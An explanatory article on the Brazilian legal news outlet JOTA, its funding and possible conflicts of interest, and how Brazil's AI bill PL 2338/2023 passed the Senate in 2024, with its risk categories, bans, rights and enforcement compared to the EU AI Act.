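# JOTA and Its Coverage of Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Bill

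## What JOTA is and how it covers Congress

JOTA is a Brazilian news company that covers the courts, Congress and the federal government, mostly for lawyers, companies, investors and officials whose work depends on what those bodies decide. The journalists Felipe Seligman, Laura Diniz and Felipe Recondo founded it in 2014, according to *Relations actives*, a listing on the financial data site Zonebourse. JOTA runs a news site with a large opinion section and sells monitoring and analysis to companies and institutions under the name JOTA PRO.

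Bill 2338/2023, the main proposal to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil, falls within JOTA's field. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that it was still under discussion there in October 2026. The bill would put duties on organisations that develop or use AI, and these would increase with the harm a system could cause. Some of those organisations are the kind of customer JOTA PRO seeks, so readers who follow the bill through JOTA have reason to ask who wrote a given text and who paid for it.

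### From the courts to Congress

Before JOTA, Seligman covered the judiciary for the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. In an interview for *How JOTA plugs the gap in coverage of Brazil's governmental institutions* (2020), published by the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), he recalled that much of this work was too technical for the average reader but not detailed enough for the lawyers and investors who needed it. Brazil had more than a million registered lawyers, thousands of law firms and millions of lawsuits, so the market for more specialised coverage was large. JOTA's *About us* adds that the judiciary had become "increasingly enmeshed with Brazilian politics" and that demand was growing for analysis and behind-the-scenes reporting.

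JOTA began with five people and covered only the judiciary. It made a profit within about a year, WAN-IFRA reported, and then extended its coverage to all three branches of government. During the years of Operation Car Wash, a vast corruption investigation, one of its newsletters was *Às Claras* ("in the clear"), which it openly aimed at lobbyists. JOTA's journalists analysed the week's events in the Supreme Court, both houses of Congress and the executive in the newsletter, according to *Specialized information*, a notice from Aberje, a Brazilian business communication association.

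By January 2020 the company had about 60 staff in Brasília, São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. A copy of the "About us" page from July 2024 also lists an office in Washington and describes the team as "nearly 40 people". The staff list on the same page has more than 80 names, so the smaller number is probably left over from an earlier version.

### What JOTA sells

In January 2020 anyone who registered could read ten articles a month for free. An individual subscription cost R$19.90 a month, then about €4.40, and bought access to the site's articles, a daily analysis of legal news and several newsletters. The site had about 600,000 unique visitors a month and 300,000 registered readers. Most of the money came from elsewhere, though. Professional subscriptions brought in 70 per cent of JOTA's income, WAN-IFRA reported, while individual subscriptions and sponsored projects together made up the other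 30 per cent. (WAN-IFRA had given JOTA its award for best digital news start-up the year before, and its article rests almost entirely on what Seligman said.)

JOTA sold its professional service in three packages, covering tax, government institutions and health, each at three levels. The basic level of the tax package included a morning newsletter and unlimited use of the site. The complete level added reports and inside information on judgments in the Supreme Court and the top chamber for tax appeals.

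The products on the 2024 page show what a client interested in Congress could buy:

- real-time coverage and analysis, with alerts by email or instant message
- tracking of bills that the client selects
- surveys of deputies' opinions on particular bills
- "stakeholder maps", which use public data and interviews to trace the influence and history of the people and companies involved

A company worried about the AI bill could therefore pay JOTA to follow it through committee and find out how deputies leaned. Seligman also described to WAN-IFRA an algorithm that estimates whether a bill will become law, and said it was more than 90 per cent accurate. He gave no baseline for comparison, and since most bills in most legislatures fail, always predicting failure might also be accurate.

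On the 2024 page, the main source of more recent numbers, JOTA claims an average of more than one million readers a month and "hundreds" of PRO subscribers, including individuals, companies, agencies and law firms. It gives no income figures there, and the 70 per cent share may have changed since 2020.

In 2019, Astella Investimentos, a Brazilian venture capital fund, paid R$6.8 million (about US$1.7 million) for a minority stake of undisclosed size in JOTA, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Venture capital fund invests in Brazilian journalism startup*. The investment was larger than JOTA's revenue in either 2017 (R$3.6 million) or 2018 (R$6 million). Most of it was for data scientists and developers at JOTA Labs, the company's data science unit. Seligman said that JOTA would "no longer simply report, but try to predict what will happen". The business database village.do lists a $933,000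 funding round in January 2022, but this is weak evidence because the database lists that round as JOTA's only one and omits Astella's investment.

### Who writes, and who answers for it

JOTA's own reporters write the news, for which the company and its editors are responsible, in sections such as JOTA's *Legislativo*, which covers Congress and carries the slogan "journalism and technology for decision-makers". The staff list from July 2024, five months before the Senate vote, names Mariana Ribas as Congress reporter, André Rossi as the reporter who monitors the legislature and the executive, and Edoardo Ghirotto as digital economy analyst, the post closest to AI regulation. People have changed jobs since then. Laura Diniz was director of content in 2024, but Felipe Recondo had the equivalent title in 2025, according to the notes for an episode of *Sem Precedentes*, JOTA's podcast about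 the Supreme Court.

PRO analysis has separate editors. Eduardo Bresciani was PRO executive editor in 2024, and Julianna Sofia held the post in February 2026, according to JOTA's podcast notes. Only paying subscribers can read this work, so the open site carries only part of what JOTA's staff have written about the AI bill.

JOTA publishes opinion in a separate area, *Opinião & Análise*, which holds guest articles and regular columns with standing titles. *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA* (Frazão, 2026), published in the column *Constituição, Empresa e Mercado* ("Constitution, Business and Market"), called for an urgent slowdown in AI development. Not all columnists come from outside JOTA. A list of JOTA items from August 2026 on the feed aggregator TagTeam (2026) includes a column by Bárbara Mengardo, who was one of JOTA's Brasília editors in 2024.

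Lawyers, academics and other specialists write the guest articles that JOTA files under *Artigos*, and they are responsible for their own arguments. A notice at the foot of one such article, *O Direito da Internet das Coisas* (Pereira Neto, Douek and colleagues, 2018), states that articles do not necessarily reflect the site's opinion and that JOTA publishes them to encourage debate and a plurality of ideas. JOTA has an opinion editor (Guilherme Magalhães in 2024), so the company is still responsible for what it chooses to publish.

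Companies and foundations can also sponsor coverage of a subject through a line of projects called *JOTA Discute* ("JOTA Debates"). Seligman told WAN-IFRA that Google, for example, "could sponsor a section on our website to discuss freedom of ...", and JOTA would then follow the discussions, rulings and bills on the subject. The sponsor chooses the topic and pays for the coverage, and JOTA produces the content, which WAN-IFRA's article describes as "independent and balanced". The addresses in the TagTeam feed show a separate area for special coverage, *coberturas especiais*, and Zonebourse states that organisations and companies sponsor JOTA's special coverage.

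These kinds of text are not always clearly separate. The article by Pereira Neto and colleagues opened a column on the internet of things that they were producing "in partnership" with JOTA. All five authors were partners in one law firm, which belonged to the consortium that had carried out the government-backed study they were presenting. They disclosed both facts but did not explain what the partnership with JOTA involved or whether anyone paid. Advertising can also appear within opinion articles. *IA, empregos e tributos* (Jardim and Ampessan, 2025) discusses how automation could erode payroll taxes and mentions in passing that the AI bill is before the Chamber. JOTA placed an advertisement for its PRO tax service between two of the article's paragraphs.

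### Clients and independence

As of 2020, JOTA earned most of its income from organisations that want to know how state decisions will affect them. Some of these clients would have duties under the AI bill, which raises the concern that they could influence what JOTA publishes.

The criticism on record concerns JOTA's investor, Astella. When Astella bought its stake, Patrícia Maurício, who teaches communications at the Catholic university PUC-Rio, told LatAm Journalism Review that the deal looked good for the fund but that she had doubts about the journalism, because "the independence of the outlet is compromised with who pays". Her reasoning would also apply to subscribers and sponsors. But she was making a general point about ownership and did not cite any story that money had changed. Seligman replied that the new partners would not influence editorial decisions and had no specific interest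 in the media.

Adriana Barsotti, a journalism professor at the business school ESPM, took a more favourable view in the same article, arguing that if companies base decisions on JOTA's information, they must trust it. The argument has some merit, because a client who needs to know whether a bill will pass loses money on a slanted forecast, which gives JOTA a commercial reason to be accurate about votes and timetables. It is weaker on the choice of subjects, since JOTA could report a vote accurately and still pay more attention to what a law costs companies than to what it does for the people it protects. Only a comparison of the articles could show whether that happens.

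JOTA's stated safeguards are broad principles. On the 2024 page, JOTA claims to be guided by "the public interest, a commitment to ethics and impartiality" and to follow rigorous journalistic standards. In the site's footer in November 2026, it promised professionals a selection of "independent and specialised" information. Neither statement includes a rule that separates sales staff from the newsroom or requires JOTA to tell readers when a company in a story is also a client.

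News publishers have their own interest in the AI bill because developers train AI systems on journalism, and publishers want the law to protect their work. At a debate covered in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), specialists and government representatives argued that AI regulation should protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. JOTA is also a publisher, so it could gain from stricter rules on the use of journalism even if some of its customers would lose.

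The opinion pages publish differing views. Frazão called for a slowdown. Albino (2026), in *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro*, argued that Brazil can write rules that draw on foreign models without copying them. Xavier (2026), in *Política de IA não pode se limitar à regulação*, wanted governments to combine the protection of rights with infrastructure, data and training. After the October election, da Hora (2026), in *A IA brasileira não começa do zero, mas precisa de direção*, argued that the next government should make the existing pieces of AI policy work together instead of creating a new policy. None of the four headlines argues for leaving AI companies alone. But four opinion pieces are a small sample, and they don't show how JOTA's staff report the news or what PRO subscribers receive.

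### How a bill passes through Congress

Both houses of Congress must approve a Brazilian bill, and a bill introduced by a senator starts in the Senate. It goes first to one or more committees, where the chair appoints a rapporteur (*relator*), the legislator who writes the report on the bill and proposes the text for the vote. The rapporteur can keep the original wording, amend it, or replace all of it with a substitute text (*substitutivo*). In August 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee adopted a rapporteur's substitute for a different bill, on the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. After the first house passes a bill, the second house can approve, reject or change it. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, an unchanged bill that the second house approves goes to the President, a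 rejected bill is shelved, and a changed bill returns to the first house. The first house then votes only on the changes, which it can accept or reject but not rewrite. The President has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can overturn a veto with an absolute majority in each house.

The AI bill began in the Senate, so senators will have the final vote on any changes the Chamber makes. This gives the Chamber a reason to negotiate before it votes. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 and said progress depended on talks with the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report at that point.

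## How the bill passed the Senate, 2019 to December 2024

Members of Congress began proposing AI laws in 2019. Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced PL 5051/2019 (*projeto de lei*, "bill"), Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo introduced PL 872/2021, according to RedeGN's opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Legal scholars criticised Valentim's bill for technical errors and for not fitting the way AI works in practice. Bismarck's bill got furthest, passing the Chamber and moving to the Senate. Senators worried that it was moving too fast and was not robust enough for the problems AI raised, according to an opinion piece in The Brazilian Report (2023), and they asked legal experts for a replacement.

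### The Commission of Jurists

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up the Commission of Jurists on 17 February 2022 to draft a substitute text for the three bills. It held its first meeting on 30 March, according to Senate minutes. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. The jurists heard twelve panels of speakers and delivered a report and a draft law in December 2022. On 3 May 2023, Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, a bill based on that draft.

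At least one of the drafters, Ana Frazão, also writes for JOTA. The minutes list her as a member of the Commission, and in a 2026 JOTA column she called for an urgent slowdown in AI development. The bill doesn't go that far and sets no limit on the pace of development. Her column came out more than three years after the jurists finished, so it had no part in the Senate debate. But because she helped draft the original text, she knows it better than most commentators and has more reason to defend it. Readers of any column she writes on the bill would need to know about that role.

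### The committee and its hearings

The Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, according to the report that its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, filed in June 2024. Carlos Viana, of the centre-right party Podemos, chaired the committee. Gomes belongs to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, the main opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The bill was a priority for both Lula's government and the leaders of Congress, according to the law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). Each side had some reason to bargain because an opposition senator was writing the text of a bill that the government wanted.

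The CTIA held ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, according to the official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The first was about the jurists' report. Later ones covered health, elections, crime, work and the choice between one central regulator and several. The speakers included officials from the data protection authority (ANPD), the telecoms regulator and the European Commission, and representatives of software companies and newspapers. Nina da Hora of the Instituto da Hora also spoke. She is probably the da Hora whose article on AI policy JOTA published after the 2026 election.

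Viana treated the jurists' draft as a starting point. According to a Senado Federal transcript, he called at a meeting in April 2024 for a law that would protect privacy and combat discrimination while leaving developers free to expand the field in Brazil. By then the committee had received the first six of almost 200 amendments. One of these, from Senator Marcos Pontes of the Liberal Party, would have replaced the whole bill.

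### Drafts and postponements in 2024

Gomes presented a preliminary text in April and rewrote it repeatedly over the next seven months:

- 7 June: Gomes files his formal report, with a substitute text.
- 12 June: The committee cancels the meeting at which it was due to consider the report.
- 18 June: Gomes presents a new version. Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton ask for time to study it, and the committee agrees to hold more hearings.
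- 4 July: Gomes reads out another version, and Viana schedules a vote for 9 July.
- 9 July: Viana postpones the vote indefinitely.
- 28 November: Gomes presents a new version after almost five months without a vote.
- 3 December: The committee postpones the vote for another two days.

The July postponement was the longest. Viana said the decision was his own and that the committee would not vote until it had clarified the text "point by point", according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). He wanted to wait until after the municipal elections in October. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator, had asked the committee that day to postpone both the debate and the vote. He also raised a point of order about the time senators had been given to study the latest version, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's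 *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

The left-wing news site Brasil de Fato instead attributed the committee's failure to vote on one of Gomes's drafts to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), as well as resistance from the right and far right. Marcos Rogério's requests are direct evidence of resistance on the right, but the evidence that lobbying had an effect is more circumstantial. After the July postponement, the committee held one more hearing, in September, on self-regulation and good practice. Its five speakers included a lawyer for the CNI and a vice-president of a technology trade group in Washington, but no one from a union or an artists' association. The committee had already heard from both kinds of group in July, however, so the September guest list doesn't show that companies had captured the process. Not all the delays came from the right,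 since Contarato belongs to Lula's Workers' Party.

Ghirotto was already JOTA's digital economy analyst that July, but his job title does not show what JOTA published about the bill. The news accounts of the negotiations given here are all from other outlets.

### Who wanted what

Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill in the week of the planned December vote. The CNI's technology director had spoken earlier at a Senate hearing, on 1 July, about how to classify risks, and a Google Brazil manager spoke in the Senate two days later about the duties of companies that develop or use AI. The banking federation and several start-ups also took part.

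Business also wanted seats in the new oversight system, the SIA. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving three to employers' confederations, arguing that they would bring knowledge of industry and the market, according to a supplementary report published by the Senado Federal. Gomes rejected that amendment but accepted many others. Shortly before the committee vote, BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* reported that he had accepted 49 in full or in part, and Covington counted 85 in the text that the committee approved. Senators had submitted 47 amendments on 2 December alone, so much of the bargaining took place in the last few days.

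The government's main dispute with the technology companies was over disinformation and the list of high-risk systems. An investigation by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), described more than a year of struggle between ministries and companies. It found that private-sector lobbying had led to several revisions.

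Digital rights groups wanted the bill to pass, with reservations. On 3 December the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the version that Gomes had presented five days earlier. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) describes the text as seeking a balance between innovation and fundamental rights and keeping the risk-based approach. The group was close to the drafting process, as its founder, Bruno Bioni, had been one of five specialists at the CTIA's hearing on the jurists' report, so its support is weak evidence of how rights groups in general saw the final text.

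### The bargains behind the vote

Both the committee and the full Senate approved the bill by symbolic vote, a procedure used when the parties have agreed and members do not record their votes individually. To get that agreement, Gomes had to settle a dispute over "information integrity". His earlier text required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and to combat disinformation. Opposition members and large technology companies said such provisions could lead to censorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*.

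On 3 December, senators from both the government and the opposition still objected to two points in the report, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. He then removed some of the disputed passages, and the government and the opposition reached the deal that allowed the committee to vote on 5 December, Brasil de Fato reported. By the time the bill left the Senate, it had lost most of its references to information integrity and freedom of expression, and its list of high-risk uses no longer included recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and similar services. Both changes suited the platforms, although they had wanted more.

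Workers lost some protections before that last round of talks. The union federation CUT had sent a lawyer to one of the July hearings. Data Privacy Brasil complained that the November text was a step backwards for workers' fundamental rights and for their constitutional right to "protection in the face of automation" under Article 7. It endorsed the text anyway, which suggests it preferred a weaker bill to another delay.

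Artists did better under the Senate text, which would require developers to disclose the protected works they use to train AI and to pay the rights holders. A campaign for such rules had begun by April 2024, when organisations wrote to the Senate asking it to protect creators and performers, as well as journalists and academics. The signatories included music rights societies, the bar association, and the national associations of newspapers, broadcasters and the press, so JOTA's own industry was part of the campaign. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke to the CTIA in July, at the same hearing as the manager from Google.

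Monte made the economic case in *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, an open letter published by Congresso em Foco, arguing that protected works are the basic inputs of AI and that no other business expects to get its inputs for free. The comparison fits companies that profit from work they did not pay for. It is less exact about the work itself, because a song used for training is still available to everyone else, unlike the steel that goes into a car. Whether developers should pay therefore depends partly on whether AI output takes income from the people who made the originals. One supporter of the bill quoted in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) said that this was already happening to digital artists, many of whom were losing work.

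Industry tried to get the copyright chapter deleted, and Data Privacy Brasil called the effort extremely worrying. Marcos Rogério submitted an amendment to take copyright out of the bill. The Senate's record lists it among the amendments that Gomes accepted in part, but the chapter survived. On the day of the final vote, artists including the singers Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena met Pacheco to support the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*.

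### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The CTIA approved Gomes's substitute text on the morning of 5 December, at its 24th meeting. Viana thanked Pacheco for working personally to find a consensus, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent, but senators wanted more time to read what the committee had approved, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported. Pacheco's bill went back on the agenda for 10 December.

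Senators submitted another 45 amendments in those five days. Esperidião Amin, of the right-wing Progressistas party, wrote 30 of them and later withdrew 14. Gomes recommended that the Senate reject all the remaining amendments. The Liberal Party, the Workers' Party and Progressistas had also asked for separate votes on particular amendments, which would have forced senators to take a position on each one. These requests came from both sides of the Senate, and all three were withdrawn before the vote. The record contains no reason for the withdrawals, but they fit Brasil de Fato's account of a deal between government and opposition.

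The Senate then approved the substitute text with one wording change in Article 44. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão as opponents. The official record adds a fourth, Magno Malta. Because there was no roll call, the vote does not show how many of the other senators actively supported the bill and how many merely let it through.

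In the same decision, the Senate shelved seven related bills. They included earlier attempts at an AI law, such as PL 5051/2019, PL 872/2021 and PL 21/2020, the last of which the Chamber had already passed. The Senate formally sent its own text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

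## The risk rules in the Senate text and the arguments over them

The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 keeps the core of the Commission of Jurists' risk-based design, but several rules are weaker than in the 2023 original. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the committee's version, which the full Senate barely changed. Both wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, which helped with the bill's drafting and backed it, so the paper is more reliable as a description of the rules than as a judgment of their merits.

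### What counts as an AI system

The bill covers machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy and infer, from the data they receive, how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition appears in *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of Câmara dos Deputados slides on the Senate text. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described it as covering "virtually any software". That is probably too broad, because a payroll program that applies a fixed tax table follows rules a person wrote and infers nothing. But many scoring tools mix fixed rules with learned ones, and regulators would have to decide which of these tools the bill covers.

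The bill doesn't apply to private use for non-economic purposes, national defence, or research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also exempts services that only store or transport data for AI systems. Article 77 leaves content moderation and recommendation on online platforms to a separate law.

The Senate text places duties on developers, distributors and organisations that use a system in their own name or for their own benefit (*aplicadores*, here "deployers"). The lawyers' institute IAB wanted the law to state clearly whether it would also apply to companies based outside Brazil.

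### Two named risk categories, not four

Before selling or using a system, a company may carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment of the system's risk level. The original 2023 bill required one for every system. The Senate text makes it optional for most companies but mandatory for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. Companies have some incentive to do the assessment because they can use it as evidence that they comply with the law. The authority can overrule the result.

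The bill names only two risk categories, excessive risk (Article 13) and high risk (Article 14), and everything else is subject to general rules. Press accounts often give four levels, which probably come from the pyramid commonly used to explain the EU AI Act. The columnist Tersandro Vilela listed excessive, high, medium and low risk, while the business newspaper Empresas & Negócios (2026) had "limited" in place of "medium". Brasil de Fato (2024) gave translation tools and virtual assistants as examples of low risk, which is reasonable shorthand for uses outside the two named categories, and noted that the bill has no list of such uses. "Medium risk" is more misleading because it suggests intermediate duties that do not exist.

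### Uses the bill would ban

Article 13 prohibits AI systems that:

- induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights
- exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same effect
- use personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour to predict whether people will commit crimes or reoffend
- help to produce or spread material showing child sexual abuse
- let public authorities score people on their social behaviour or personality, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, to decide their access to services
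- work as autonomous weapons
- identify people remotely by their biometrics, in real time and in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions

The ban on autonomous weapons was a gain for rights groups critical of the bill. In May 2024 the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups had called the draft's rules on such weapons surprisingly permissive. But the ban may matter less than it seems because the bill exempts national defence, so the ban would mostly restrict the police and private companies.

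The first ban is hard to apply to chatbots. Zanatta and Rielli thought it would cover language models that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and cited the death of a 14-year-old in the United States who had used one compulsively. The ban clearly covers a product built to push users towards harm, but it may not cover a general chatbot that does so occasionally and against its developer's wishes.

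### The high-risk list

Article 14 allows a second group of uses subject to extra duties. Zanatta and Rielli listed twelve:

- operating critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity
- selecting and assessing students
- hiring, managing and dismissing workers
- deciding who gets essential public or private services, including welfare
- ranking emergency calls by priority
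- helping judges to establish facts or apply the law
- driving autonomous vehicles in public areas
- assisting with medical diagnoses and procedures
- analysing large sets of crime data to find patterns and behavioural profiles
- assessing evidence or predicting offences for administrative authorities
- recognising emotions from biometric data
- deciding whether to admit people to the country

Many entries on the high-risk list apply only under certain conditions. A medical system is high-risk only where it involves significant risks to physical or mental health, and a student selection system only if it is a determining factor in the decision. Credit scoring was on the 2023 list but has no entry of its own in the Senate text. A regulator could still argue that credit is an essential private service.

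Article 15 allows authorities to regulate the classification and add new uses, according to how likely and severe the harm is. The SIA would publish the list. Gomes's earlier draft also included risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism among the criteria. Without those criteria, and with Article 77 in place, a regulator would find it difficult to add social media recommendation systems later.

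### Impact assessments and the rights of affected people

A developer or deployer that puts a high-risk system on the market must first carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. It must identify the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, set out measures to reduce the risks, and judge how well those measures work. Companies can choose their own method. A company's share of the work depends on its role, and it can ask others in the supply chain for the information it needs. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

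The original 2023 version required companies to notify the authority of every high-risk system and send it both the preliminary assessment and the impact assessment, according to the law firm BMA. Under the Senate text, later regulation will determine when a company must share its assessment with a regulator. A weak assessment could therefore go unnoticed unless the public conclusions reveal the problem.

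People affected by any AI system covered by the bill have the right to know they are dealing with one, to privacy and data protection, and to protection from unlawful or abusive discrimination. The last right also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. For high-risk systems, people can also ask for an explanation of a decision, contest the decision, and have a human review it. Explanations must be free and in simple language, but trade secrets can limit them.

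The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), gave the right to contest a decision to anyone facing one with legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. The Senate text makes that right depend on the system's risk category instead. A person seriously harmed by a system not on the high-risk list would lose the right under this bill, although data protection law might still help. The contents of the list therefore matter to the public as well as to companies.

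### General-purpose and generative models

General-purpose systems can do many tasks, so their risk is hard to judge from one intended use. The bill therefore has separate rules for them and for generative AI. Developers of generative systems must do the preliminary assessment and put an identifier in synthetic content so people can check where it came from. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning significant harm to individual and social rights, must also describe the model, document its risks and summarize its training data.

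An earlier version required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and access to information before they sold the system. Gomes deleted this requirement in the final text. The remaining rules for these models mostly cover documentation and labelling, unless someone uses the models for a purpose on the high-risk list.

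The copyright rules would require disclosure and payment, and would let rights holders object to the use of their work in training. Research bodies, libraries, museums and schools would be exempt from all three if they had lawful access to the work, had no commercial purpose and used no more than they needed.

### Liability and fines

The original 2023 bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk AI strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove fault. For other systems, it reversed the burden of proof. The Senate text drops these rules and relies on existing law instead, applying the Consumer Defence Code to consumer cases and the Civil Code or special laws to the rest. Judges must still reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

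This is better for companies that feared automatic liability for everything on the high-risk list. The effect on victims depends on their relationship with the company. A bank's customer can rely on consumer law, where strict liability is already common, but a rejected job applicant may have a harder case.

Penalties range from a warning or fine to a suspension or a ban on data processing. The maximum fine is R$50 million per infringement, about US$8 million at the December 2024 exchange rate. For a private company, a fine also can't exceed 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil.

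### The SIA and the ANPD

The jurists' draft gave enforcement to one central authority. The Senate text spreads it across the SIA, a system in which the ANPD coordinates existing regulators such as Anatel (telecoms), Anvisa (health products), Anac (aviation) and the Central Bank. These regulators would handle AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would write rules for activities that have no regulator. The ANPD would also set procedures for impact assessments and represent Brazil in international bodies. A cooperation council called CRIA would write guidelines, and a committee of scientists and specialists, CECIA, would advise on technical development.

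The regulators could open sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company tests a system for a limited time with some rules suspended. Small businesses, start-ups and research institutions would have priority.

### Facial recognition on a phone and in the street

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face compares that face with one stored template. It doesn't identify strangers in public, so Article 13 does not ban it. Article 14 classifies biometric systems that recognise emotions as high-risk, but excludes systems used only to confirm a specific person's identity, so the phone is not high-risk either. Its owner has no duties because the bill does not cover private use. The manufacturer must still respect privacy and non-discrimination, so a phone that often failed to recognise Black users could lead to a complaint.

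Suppose a police force connects street cameras to a database and checks every passer-by against it. This is real-time remote identification in a public space, which Article 13 prohibits unless one of four exceptions applies:

- A judge has authorised it in a criminal investigation, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, the offence is not minor, and the police cannot get the evidence another way.
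- The police are looking for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety.
- Someone is committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, and the police notify a judge immediately.
- The police are recapturing an escaped defendant, or enforcing an arrest warrant or a court's restrictive order.

The last exception could undercut much of the ban. To find one person with an outstanding warrant, the cameras have to scan everyone else too, and a city with many warrants could try to justify leaving them on permanently. The bill requires the use to be proportionate, strictly necessary and under judicial supervision, and a public authority must review what the system infers. Whether the exception stays narrow would probably depend on how courts apply those conditions.

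Brasil de Fato used the same contrast between phones and mass surveillance but described surveillance as high-risk. It is more accurate to call it prohibited with exceptions. The ban covers only real-time identification, so it would not apply if the police searched last week's recordings. That search could still count as high-risk crime analysis, and a public authority using biometric identification would need an impact assessment.

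### What the bill took from the EU AI Act

The jurists wrote their draft in 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, so they could not have copied the final version. Gomes's last drafts came after the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The two compare as follows:

| | Senate text, December 2024 | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Seven groups of uses, including autonomous weapons | Eight groups, including untargeted scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition at work and in schools; military uses are outside the Act |
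| High risk | Twelve listed uses, which regulators can extend | Uses in eight areas, which the European Commission can amend, plus AI in certain regulated products |
| Rights of affected people | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for all systems; explanation, challenge and human review for high risk | Notice in certain cases, explanation of some high-risk decisions, and complaints to an authority |
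| Civil liability | Existing law, with a reversed burden of proof in some cases | No liability rules |
| Highest fine | R$50 million per infringement, within 2 per cent of revenue in Brazil | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower) |
| Enforcement | Sector regulators coordinated by the ANPD | National authorities, with the EU's AI Office supervising general-purpose models |

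Like the Act, the bill is structured around bans and a high-risk list, and the two lists overlap on schools, jobs, essential services, policing and borders, among other areas. Sandboxes, labels for synthetic content and the idea of systemic risk also have close European counterparts. The definitions of an AI system are nearly the same, but both follow wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the bill did not necessarily take its definition from the Act.

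The bill leaves out most of the EU AI Act's product-safety requirements. In the EU, developers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark before sale. Brazil would rely instead on impact assessments, which cover more organisations than the EU's fundamental rights assessment. The EU requires that assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. The EU also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, while the Senate text has no numerical threshold.

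Brazil's additions include broader individual rights, a duty to pay for copyrighted training material, and rules on the burden of proof. The industry federation FIEMG (2025) described the bill as a rights-based model, a description that fits these additions better than it fits the risk categories.

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Brazil's use of existing regulators therefore differs less from the EU model than Zanatta and Rielli suggested when they described it as centralised.

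### The case against: cost and uncertainty

JOTA has published people on different sides of this design. Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, helped draft it. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, criticised the bill's model in slides for the Senate that also cite his January 2024 JOTA article on copyright. The detailed arguments below appeared in technical notes and other press outlets.

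Assessments and documentation take money and staff, which large companies can spare more easily. According to the cost argument, fear of fines and lawsuits then discourages small companies from building anything that might count as high-risk, leaving Brazil with fewer products of its own and more dependent on foreign suppliers. Empresas & Negócios made part of this case and considered the maximum fine of R$50 million proportionate for a multinational.

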